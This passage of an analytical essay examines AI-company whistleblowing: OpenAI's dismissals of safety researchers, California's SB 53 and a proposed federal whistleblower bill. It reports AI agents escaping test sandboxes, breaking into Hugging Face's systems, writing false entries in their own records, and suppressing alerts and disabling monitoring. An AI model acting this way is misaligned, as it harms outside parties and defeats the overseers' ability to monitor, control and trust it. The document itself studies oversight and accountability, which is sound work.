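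The request to protect people who publish confidential information is the hardest to grant. A sincere employee can misread the evidence, as Blake Lemoine probably did at Google, and a company cannot make information secret again once a newspaper has printed it. The signatories partly addressed this objection by accepting that people should use an anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists. They did not settle who decides whether a process is adequate, or when it has failed.

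### What the companies have done about the requests

OpenAI and Anthropic have largely met the request on nondisparagement. In October 2024 Anthropic committed in its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that nondisparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clauses exist. Anthropic revises the policy often, so anyone relying on this commitment should check the current version. California's SB 53 now also limits contracts that would stop staff from reporting certain dangers.

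Anonymous reporting has improved since 2023. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the investigation into Altman's brief removal that year gave employees no way to share information confidentially. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Others may have followed since. A published policy lets outsiders see where an employee's report would go and who would read it.

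A company hotline still falls short of what the signatories wanted. "Verifiably anonymous" implies that employees can check that nobody is able to identify them, and a company's promise not to look doesn't let them do so.

A concern can also reach the right people inside a company without the public hearing of it. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent to Altman on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers added that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter from Casar had not mentioned these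 warnings. If the report is right, the two employees raised their concern internally, as a reporting policy asks, but the public learned of it only after the break-in.

The independent organisation proposed in the letter now exists in a limited form, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic told staff to share information with METR, with some exceptions, according to The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's arrangement is stricter. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. An on-call engineer without that approval therefore could not tell Apollo about a failed shutdown without OpenAI knowing.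 OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for such programmes exist yet.

The evidence on whether OpenAI tolerates open criticism is mixed. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower AI development. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Tomek Korbak wrote on Twitter while he still worked there that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI later dismissed him.

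No leading AI company appears to have promised not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information. OpenAI has put effort into finding them.

### The 2024 dismissals and the search for leakers

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, as The Information first reported. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it was not clear what the two had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

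Aschenbrenner gave his version on a podcast that June, and thezvi's *OpenAI #8* summarises it with the warning that it is only one side. He said he had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign after it removed Altman. He said he had also written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and had shared it with board members after a security incident. According to him, the alleged leak was a document of safety and security ideas that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI later told The New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal and that it disagreed with many of his claims. The account does not include Izmailov's side, and what Aschenbrenner says about himself shouldn't be assumed to apply to Izmailov.

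According to AIWI, OpenAI has since used a custom version of ChatGPT to trace leakers by comparing news articles with the company's internal messages and documents. The Information reported this in February 2026, based on one anonymous source.

Such a tool finds people who had access to the information, who may or may not include the person who passed it on. If 40 employees could read a document, investigators might question 39 who did not leak it, so employees other than the leaker become afraid too. The tool also limits what reporters can safely print, because a sentence that closely follows an internal message is easy to match. A careful reporter will paraphrase heavily and leave out times and machine names, so readers lose the details that would let them check the story.

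### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety, on or about 1 October 2026. The date comes from Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by advocates for whistleblowers that puts the dismissals two days after technology companies signed a safety accord at the White House. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Some reports describe all three as investigators of the break-in, but the researchers' letter doesn't describe Wang that way. Wang worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

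The background was a dispute over whether people would still be able to read the reasoning that AI models write out as they work, which safety staff check for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni and others at OpenAI had drafted a proposal that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot see. On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". Within weeks the company opened an investigation into the leak, and its security team questioned the three researchers, among others.

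Each of the three describes a different reason for dismissal. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents.

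Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denies. According to The Wall Street Journal, he said he had removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and that OpenAI had given him permission to speak to Greenblatt. Investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing information to The Information, but Greenblatt denies it.

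Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, she had asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it, and the IT department had not acted. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

They jointly deny being the source of The Information's article and say it damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also say the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was writing its policies "in real time".

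OpenAI's account is shorter, but it consistently attributes the dismissals to the employees' conduct. It first said, in a statement quoted by thezvi, that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that all three had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that using the messaging app Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the dismissals. In Wang's case, the company said it had no problem with the access to the email account itself, which leaves unclear what it did object to.

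OpenAI denies that safety concerns played any part in the dismissals. It said that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it had championed the three researchers' voices, and that it agreed with them on the need to keep models monitorable. Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company made its case in an internal memo as well as in public. OpenAI declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. Employers often have good reasons for this, including the privacy of the people they dismiss and the risk of a lawsuit.

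Several facts support OpenAI. The three had criticised the company openly for months without losing their jobs. Hundreds of colleagues signed the same petition as Wang, and none are reported to have lost their jobs. A company that promises outside evaluators access may still insist that staff use approved channels, so Koch is too quick to complain that OpenAI dismissed people for doing what it had promised to do. On the other side, Korbak says OpenAI gave him no written reasons. OpenAI could easily refute this if it were false, but it has not done so in its published statements. thezvi also notes that OpenAI did not say whether it had told the researchers about the further breach of trust.

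Nobody outside the company has seen evidence that any of the researchers passed on confidential information, and nobody has shown who leaked to The Information. The managers' motive is also unproved. It is the hardest of the three to establish, since even when an employee has really breached a policy, the company may choose to act on the breach because it finds that person troublesome.

The best evidence about the chats may no longer exist, since some of the Signal conversations were deleted automatically. The written policy that applied in August would show whether the rules were as clear as OpenAI says. Messages between Balesni and his managers would show what the managers had authorised. The researchers' explanation would become much more likely if other employees whom investigators questioned had used Signal in the same way, had not pressed for more monitoring, and had kept their jobs.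 Casar and his colleagues asked OpenAI for some of this information, including what the three shared and with whom, and set a deadline of 13 November.

None of this bears directly on whether OpenAI lost control of a particular model. The three researchers say they were dismissed over their dealings with outsiders and an email account, and their letter does not describe a new escape. A forecaster who treats the dismissals as a sign that OpenAI is hiding another incident is assuming something the researchers have not claimed.

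### How much a costly statement proves

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign the nondisparagement agreement is good evidence that he meant his criticism of OpenAI. It is not evidence about the India test in particular, because he gave up the money so that he could speak freely in general.

Having to make a sacrifice to speak out makes a whistleblower's account more credible only if it discourages false accounts more than true ones. It probably discourages liars, but an engineer who has misread a log is just as willing to make the sacrifice as one who has read it correctly.

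The invented engineer's case shows roughly how large the effect could be. The earlier calculation put true accounts at 20 percent and false ones at 2 percent (0.5 points from lies and 1.5 from mistakes). Suppose fear of dismissal silences half of the honest people who would have spoken, whether right or mistaken, and four-fifths of the liars. True accounts fall to 10 percent and false ones to 0.85 percent. The likelihood ratio rises from 10 to about 12, and the probability that the engineer is right rises only from 34 to 38 percent, while the public hears half as many true accounts.

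The risk of speaking out also depends on when a person does it. OpenAI's three researchers had already lost their jobs when they published their letter, so they risked less than they would have in September, and they had their reputations to defend. Readers shouldn't give their account the extra credit they might give one from someone who still had a job to lose, though this doesn't make it false.

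### What fear does to silence

Silence is weaker evidence that nothing happened if staff are afraid to talk. Suppose that an escape has a prior probability of 5 percent, that nobody gives a false account, and that so many people would know about an escape that there is an 80 percent chance one of them would speak out. Hearing nothing then lowers the probability to about 1 percent. If fear halves the chance that anybody speaks, to 40 percent, hearing nothing lowers it only to about 3 percent. If only two or three people would know, silence is weak evidence even without fear, so fear changes little.

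It is uncertain whether OpenAI's staff are more afraid. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues said they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns, but his evidence is second-hand and he has an interest in the answer. Even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is right, though, its staff learned that contacting an outside evaluator through the wrong app can count against them. Cautious people who don't know exactly where the limits are will stay well inside them.

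Fear has not stopped the leaks. Axios published its report on unreleased models almost two months after the dismissals, though its sources were anonymous and gave few details that anyone could check. Fear may therefore reduce named, detailed accounts more than it reduces the total number of accounts, so hearing only vague stories does not mean that nobody has a precise one.

California's lawsuit is the clearest example of why employees' silence doesn't show that a lab kept control of its models. A court filing, not an employee, made public the 80-odd losses of control that OpenAI allegedly admitted to the California Attorney General. Many may have been minor, and staff who saw them may have kept quiet because they thought them too routine to mention, rather than out of fear.

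## What California's SB 53 lets an insider report, and to whom

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law protects some employees who report certain dangers, which can include an agent's escape, to a few specified recipients. It also requires AI companies to report a narrow class of incidents to the state.

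The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds provisions to three state codes. The Government Code provisions only plan a public computing cluster. The Business and Professions Code provisions govern what companies must publish and report, and the Labor Code provisions govern how companies may treat employees who speak up. The last two sets of provisions define the key terms slightly differently.

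### Which companies and which dangers

A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion). A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Some duties apply only to large developers.

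Outsiders often can't tell which companies qualify as frontier developers, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, found only two publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, of which only OpenAI counted as large. The list has probably grown since then.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

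- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, from information people could easily get elsewhere, and from harm the model did not materially contribute to.

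A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state. The table lists the four kinds in the Business and Professions Code and applies them to the hypothetical engineer's case, in which the agent hurt nobody. Model weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds.

| Kind of incident | What else the law requires | Does the engineer's case qualify? |
|---|---|---|
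| Unauthorised access to the model's weights, or changing or removing them | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes about | Harm resulting from it | No |
| Loss of control of the model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| The model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring | A materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the deception | Only if the agent did this |

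The statute does not define "loss of control". If a company tried all night to stop an agent and failed, the incident would fully meet the working definition, but the company could still have nothing to report if nobody was hurt and the agent deceived nobody.

The Labor Code defines a critical safety incident more broadly than SB 53's reporting rules do. Its definition covers any general-purpose model a frontier developer makes, including those below the computing threshold, and it includes a theft of weights that causes only property damage. But the Labor Code uses the term only to define which employees the law protects, so the broader definition does not add to what companies must report. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the Labor Code definition. A journalist who used that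 definition to check whether a company had broken its duty to report could reach the wrong answer.

### What an employee must believe, and whom they may tell

SB 53 gives its strongest protections to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this probably includes most staff whose work relates to AI safety, and perhaps anyone responsible for information security, but a court could limit the term to the few people who work on catastrophic risks. The definition generally excludes contractors. The law would not have protected staff at Irregular, the contractor on Meta's and Anthropic's tests, for reporting what they saw.

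To be protected, a covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's rules on publishing and reporting. An engineer who makes a reasonable mistake about a log has the same protection as one who reads it correctly, so a report's legal protection is not evidence that the report is true.

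The employee may take the information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* points out that the law does not specify whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority", or whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. California's is much more likely, because the statute also requires the Attorney General to send yearly summaries of employees' reports to the state's Legislature and governor. Whether Congress counts is less clear, so an employee who plans to call a senator should ask a lawyer first.

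A frontier developer may not use a contract, rule or policy to prevent a covered employee from making these reports. The company could not, for example, enforce a nondisclosure agreement to stop a qualifying report to the Attorney General. The text does not mention former employees. An exit agreement that someone signs while still employed seems to fall under the ban, though that is an interpretation of the wording, not a court ruling.

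Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending each one a written notice at least once a year and getting an acknowledgement. If a company sends individual notices, a reporter can ask a witness whether they received one. Receiving one is good evidence that the company considers the witness covered.

### The anonymous channel inside the company

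Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously to the company. The company must update anyone who reports each month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in a report.

The internal reporting channel creates dated records of who knew about a problem. Suppose an engineer reports a model's escape through the channel in March, and in August the company denies that its managers had heard of it. The quarterly report to directors would help show whether the denial was true, although an outsider would probably need a lawsuit or a leak to see it.

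An employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI notes that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them. The law also does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify the person who reported. If only 30 people can use the channel and five of them could have read the log, the company may be able to identify that person easily.

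### Remedies for retaliation

An employee who sues must first show that the protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than the employee's, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons.

Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI shows how the law might apply. He says OpenAI gave his conversations with METR as the reason. SB 53 would probably not protect those conversations, because METR is not on its list of recipients. Korbak believes OpenAI really dismissed him for his warnings about monitoring. SB 53 could protect those warnings if he gave them to managers, had reasonable cause to think they showed a danger of the required kind, and was a covered employee under California law. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway,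 and might have to produce records that it has so far kept private.

A court can order temporary relief before the case is decided if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. It must consider whether the employer's retaliation would deter other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. A successful plaintiff can recover lawyers' fees.

LawAI puts the maximum fine for violating the whistleblower protections at $10,000, while a large developer that fails to report an incident can owe up to $1 million per violation. A $10,000 fine is negligible for a company with billions in revenue, so the prospect of a lawsuit, with damages and internal messages read out in court, is probably a stronger deterrent.

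### Would the law protect the engineer?

An infrastructure engineer may be a covered employee, depending on their duties. The Labor Code's wider definition helps an engineer who secures the machines that hold model weights, because that engineer is responsible for addressing the risk of theft. An engineer who only keeps the servers running has a weaker claim. Being on call for agent tests would help, since part of that job is responding when something goes wrong.

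The engineer doesn't need to show that anyone was hurt, because the law also protects reports about danger. The harder requirement is having reasonable cause to think that the company's activities could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent that can break into hospital systems might meet that test even if it did nothing harmful during its nine hours. A log of an agent leaving its sandbox to download software would be much less convincing. The engineer might not know what the model can do, because another team tested its capabilities.

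The other option is to report a violation of SB 53. The company has not broken its duty to report incidents unless the agent deceived it in the required way, so it matters to the engineer whether the agent hid from the monitoring or switched it off. But large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Suppose the company promised in its framework that staff would monitor every agent test at all hours, and the logs show that nobody was watching. The company may then have broken the law even though the escape itself was not reportable.

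The law also bars the company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management of that risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If the company announced the following week that no agent had ever left its test environment, the engineer could report that too, provided the claim was material to the company's management of catastrophic risk.

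SB 53 would not protect a call to a journalist, even in an emergency. If an engineer reported to the Attorney General and then called a newspaper, the company could not lawfully punish the engineer for the first report if it qualified, but it could argue that it dismissed the engineer for the call. This is SB 53's biggest limitation for anyone who relies on press reports, because the law mainly protects reports the public can't see.

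### What the general whistleblower law adds

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which long predates SB 53, protects employees who report violations of the law. According to Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, it applies to almost every private and public employer in the state and also protects employees who refuse to do something illegal. Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021) lists the recipients of protected reports, who include government and law enforcement agencies, the employee's superiors, colleagues with authority to investigate, and any public body holding an inquiry.

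The general law therefore covers engineers whom SB 53 may leave out, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe that what they report is illegal. It would protect any employee who reported that the company had ignored its own framework. It also protects employees who report violations to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives companies' incident reports. SB 53 does not list that office among the recipients its own protections cover.

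An escape might also break a law unrelated to AI. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute says that if a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, it would probably have violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It is less clear whether a company violates the act when its agent breaks in by accident, because the offences generally require intent.

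The engineer could also cite the Attorney General's lawsuit alleging that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. This is only an allegation, but a company would struggle to argue that an engineer was unreasonable to believe what the Attorney General has pleaded in court.

Like SB 53, the general law does not cover contractors or list journalists as recipients of reports. An employer that retaliates may have to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages, according to *Whistleblower Posting Notice*, Foothill College's copy of the notice that employers display. Covered employees can also make SB 53 reports through the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which refers calls to the appropriate authority. LawAI objects that the Attorney General's channel need not be confidential. That seems too strong for the hotline, since callers' identities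 are confidential according to Tofigh Law's summary of the Labor Code.

### What the public would ever see

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. Both periods start at discovery, so if an agent ran unnoticed for a month, the company would still have the full period to report it.

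The report must give the event's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. The company first decides whether an event qualifies. If it wrongly decides that one does not, the state may never find out unless an insider speaks up.

Members of the public can report incidents too. They and developers can submit reports confidentially through a portal linked from the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, so a report by the engineer could go unread.

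SB 53 exempts incident reports and covered employees' reports from public records requests. It also exempts the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers submit, normally every three months. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports and employees' reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) wrote that state lawmakers and the governor will see incident reports, perhaps with redactions, but the statute does not require officials to share them.

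From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must each send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report. The Office's report covers the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General's covers the reports made by covered employees. The records exemption does not list these yearly reports, so the public should be able to get them. But they may contain only anonymised and aggregated information, and must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

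Such a summary could almost never confirm a particular event. Suppose the engineer's logs show that the agent deceived its monitors in a way that made the escape reportable. Suppose also that the escape, if it happened, has a 50 percent chance of appearing in the yearly count, and that some other incident has a 40 percent chance of appearing either way. The probability of a count of at least one is then 70 percent if the engineer is right and 40 percent if not. Such a count would raise the earlier estimate of 34 percent for the engineer's account to about 47 percent, and a count of zero would lower it to about 20 percent.

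The Attorney General's summary could be even more misleading. If it records one employee's report about an escaped agent, that employee may be the engineer rather than a second witness.

If the Office of Emergency Services designates a federal rule with equivalent or stricter requirements, a developer can follow that rule instead of California's, even if it does not involve reporting to the state. California's yearly count could then miss the incident.

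### The Hugging Face break-in and the law's first year

At a state hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

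Nobody died in the break-in and no injuries were reported, so it could plausibly count as a critical safety incident only if a model had deceived its developer. SB 53 excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability. A lawyer could argue that the false entries METR's reviewers found in the agents' records show that the agents deceived OpenAI outside a test of deception. The state could answer that the deception did not subvert OpenAI's controls, or did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk. In the reported remark, Snow did not explain which part of the threshold the hack failed to meet.

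OpenAI's October disclosure about agents that could suppress alerts may come closer to a reportable incident, since the Associated Press reported that those agents could also disable monitoring. OpenAI would have had 15 days to tell the state if agents had actually used deception to do this outside a test of that behaviour, and if the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The report would be confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

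California has so far pursued OpenAI mainly by other means. Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with a subpoena around the end of September as part of his investigation. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) invited anyone with information about this or similar incidents to come forward. SB 53 protects employees who report to the Attorney General, provided the information meets the law's tests.

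Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Press accounts give public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law as the grounds and do not mention a violation of SB 53. He wants the court to order monitoring and secure test environments, and seeks $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls risky.

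The news coverage of the hearing and the lawsuit mentions no incident report filed under SB 53 and no penalty imposed under it. This is weak evidence that companies have filed no reports, since the law keeps them secret. A penalty would be harder to hide, because the Attorney General can collect one only by suing.

### The complaints, and the case for a narrow law

Critics had already objected to SB 53's whistleblower provisions. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards. LawAI's main objection is to the threshold for catastrophic risk. Read literally, the law does not protect an employee who reports only a fear that a model could kill 49 people. New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person. Because the harm must come from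 a single incident, SB 53 also excludes a model that might kill hundreds of people at different times. It excludes cyberattacks directed by a human, whatever their scale.

At least one amendment strengthened the bill by lowering the threshold for deaths. An analysis from the summer of 2025 by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed it as more than 100, and the committee's later analysis listed it as more than 50.

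The earlier analysis described SB 53 as a "light-touch" law that would hold large developers accountable through transparency. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. He also defended SB 53 to KQED as a meaningful law that the governor would sign, so the realistic alternative in 2025 may have been no law.

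Supporters of a narrow law also worry about acting on poor evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that rules written too early can lock in bad policy, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. It recommends letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving officials the means to check it. The report still concludes that California must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Some of its contributors have since joined the state's emergency office, Anthropic or OpenAI, so they know the subject well but may not be neutral.

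The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is sensible, because too many minor reports could hide a serious one. But if OpenAI had reported all of its 80-odd losses of control, a small team could have read them. It is easier to justify keeping the technical details of an escape confidential than its date and the company's name, which the state could publish once the danger had passed.

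OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state registry of auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

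The argument about burdens is much weaker for whistleblower protections. Each incident report takes up a company's time, but protecting a contractor who reports an escape adds little burden unless the company retaliates. Auditors and outside testers may soon see more escapes. Unless other laws protect them, SB 53 leaves them to rely on their contracts and their clients' goodwill.

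## Protection beyond California: the federal bill and EU rules

An engineer who works outside California, or who wants to take a log to a US senator, can't count on SB 53. No general federal law protects whistleblowers. Congress has protected them one industry or one kind of wrongdoing at a time, so an insider at an AI company has to find a statute that covers their case.

### What federal law already protects

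Securities law offers one route to protection. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report possible breaches of securities law to the SEC. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, notes that AI staff could use it if, for example, a publicly traded company broke those laws while seeking investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. Either law would probably help an engineer who reported a model's escape only if the company had misled investors about it, for example by assuring them that no agent had ever left its sandboxes.

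The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who thinks a model's escape was dangerous but legal does not qualify. The immunity also doesn't cover disclosures to reporters or stop the company from firing the engineer.

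Federal law protects some workers who report a danger even when nobody has broken a law. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Nuclear and aviation workers have their own statutes, which Smulison cites in *The Future of AI Regulation* to argue for an AI equivalent. Another law protects employees of federal contractors. It might protect staff at an AI company that sells to the government, but it is uncertain whether it would cover a report that a model escaped during a test unrelated to the contract.

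In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider a hypothetical OpenAI employee who saw the risk of the Hugging Face break-in beforehand and warned a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether any federal law would have protected that person. State laws would not reliably have done so either, because most protect only reports of illegal conduct.

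### Who the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, is meant to fill the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in the Senate as S. 1792, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 3460. Neither chamber had passed it by early November 2026, so the protections for insiders described below are only proposed.

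The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays such a person for work. It sets no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it would apply to a small start-up as well as to OpenAI. The bill also forbids retaliation in the terms of "post-employment". A company that shut a former engineer out of a share sale for writing to Congress would probably break that rule.

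People who test models for outside organisations are in a weaker position. Suppose a researcher at METR finds that a lab misreported a test and tells a senator. The bill would stop METR, as their employer, from dismissing them, but it would not clearly stop the lab from cutting off their access. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI and another non-profit, want the bill to cover anyone who has access to a company's private AI systems under a written agreement. Courts and officials once read Sarbanes-Oxley just as narrowly. That law's Senate sponsors, including Grassley, complained in 2010 that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary.

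### What they could report

The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A reasonable belief is enough in either case, so an engineer who misreads a log in good faith could still be protected.

The federal bill defines an AI security vulnerability as a lapse in security that could allow a person, including a foreign entity, to acquire advanced AI technology by theft or other means. The technology must be at or above the state of the art when the lapse happens. William Saunders claimed that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4, and a lapse like that would have fitted this definition well.

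An AI violation can be either of two things:

- a breach of federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" when AI may endanger public safety, public health or national security and the danger is "substantial and specific".

The federal bill covers a company's failure to respond to a danger even if the company broke no law, which answers the main complaint of the people who signed the 2024 right to warn letter. It also doesn't have SB 53's threshold for catastrophic harm. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts applying the same "substantial and specific" test to federal employees have not required a catastrophe. But the danger must be specific, so a general warning like Jacob Coxon's, that nobody knows how to control AI, would probably fail.

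The table applies these definitions to five versions of the invented engineer's night.

| What the records show | Clause | Would a report qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran commands on outside machines, but the model's weights stayed on the company's servers | Security vulnerability | Doubtful, unless a person could have used the same gap to reach the weights |
| The agent copied the weights to the outside machines | Security vulnerability | Probably |
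| The agent broke into a stranger's machines | Breach of federal law | Possibly, if the engineer reasonably believes that the company broke the law |
| Staff knew the agent could attack hospitals and let it run all night | Failure to respond | Probably |
| Staff closed the gap by noon and told nobody | Failure to respond | Uncertain |

### Does a model's own escape count?

The words "by a person" cause the difficulty in the first two rows. US law treats companies and other organisations as persons for many purposes, but not software. A model that escapes on its own therefore hasn't been "acquired" by a person, and an engineer who reported only the escape would be relying on a clause about theft.

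The clause, however, covers a lapse that could potentially have let somebody obtain the technology, even without an actual theft. If the agent copied the weights to a rented server, the server's owner or a hacker could have taken them, and "other means" is broad enough to include finding a copy that a model left behind. The engineer would need to establish whether the weights left the company's data centre, because an agent can run commands on a distant machine while the model directing it stays there. The access log alone may not show whether the weights moved.

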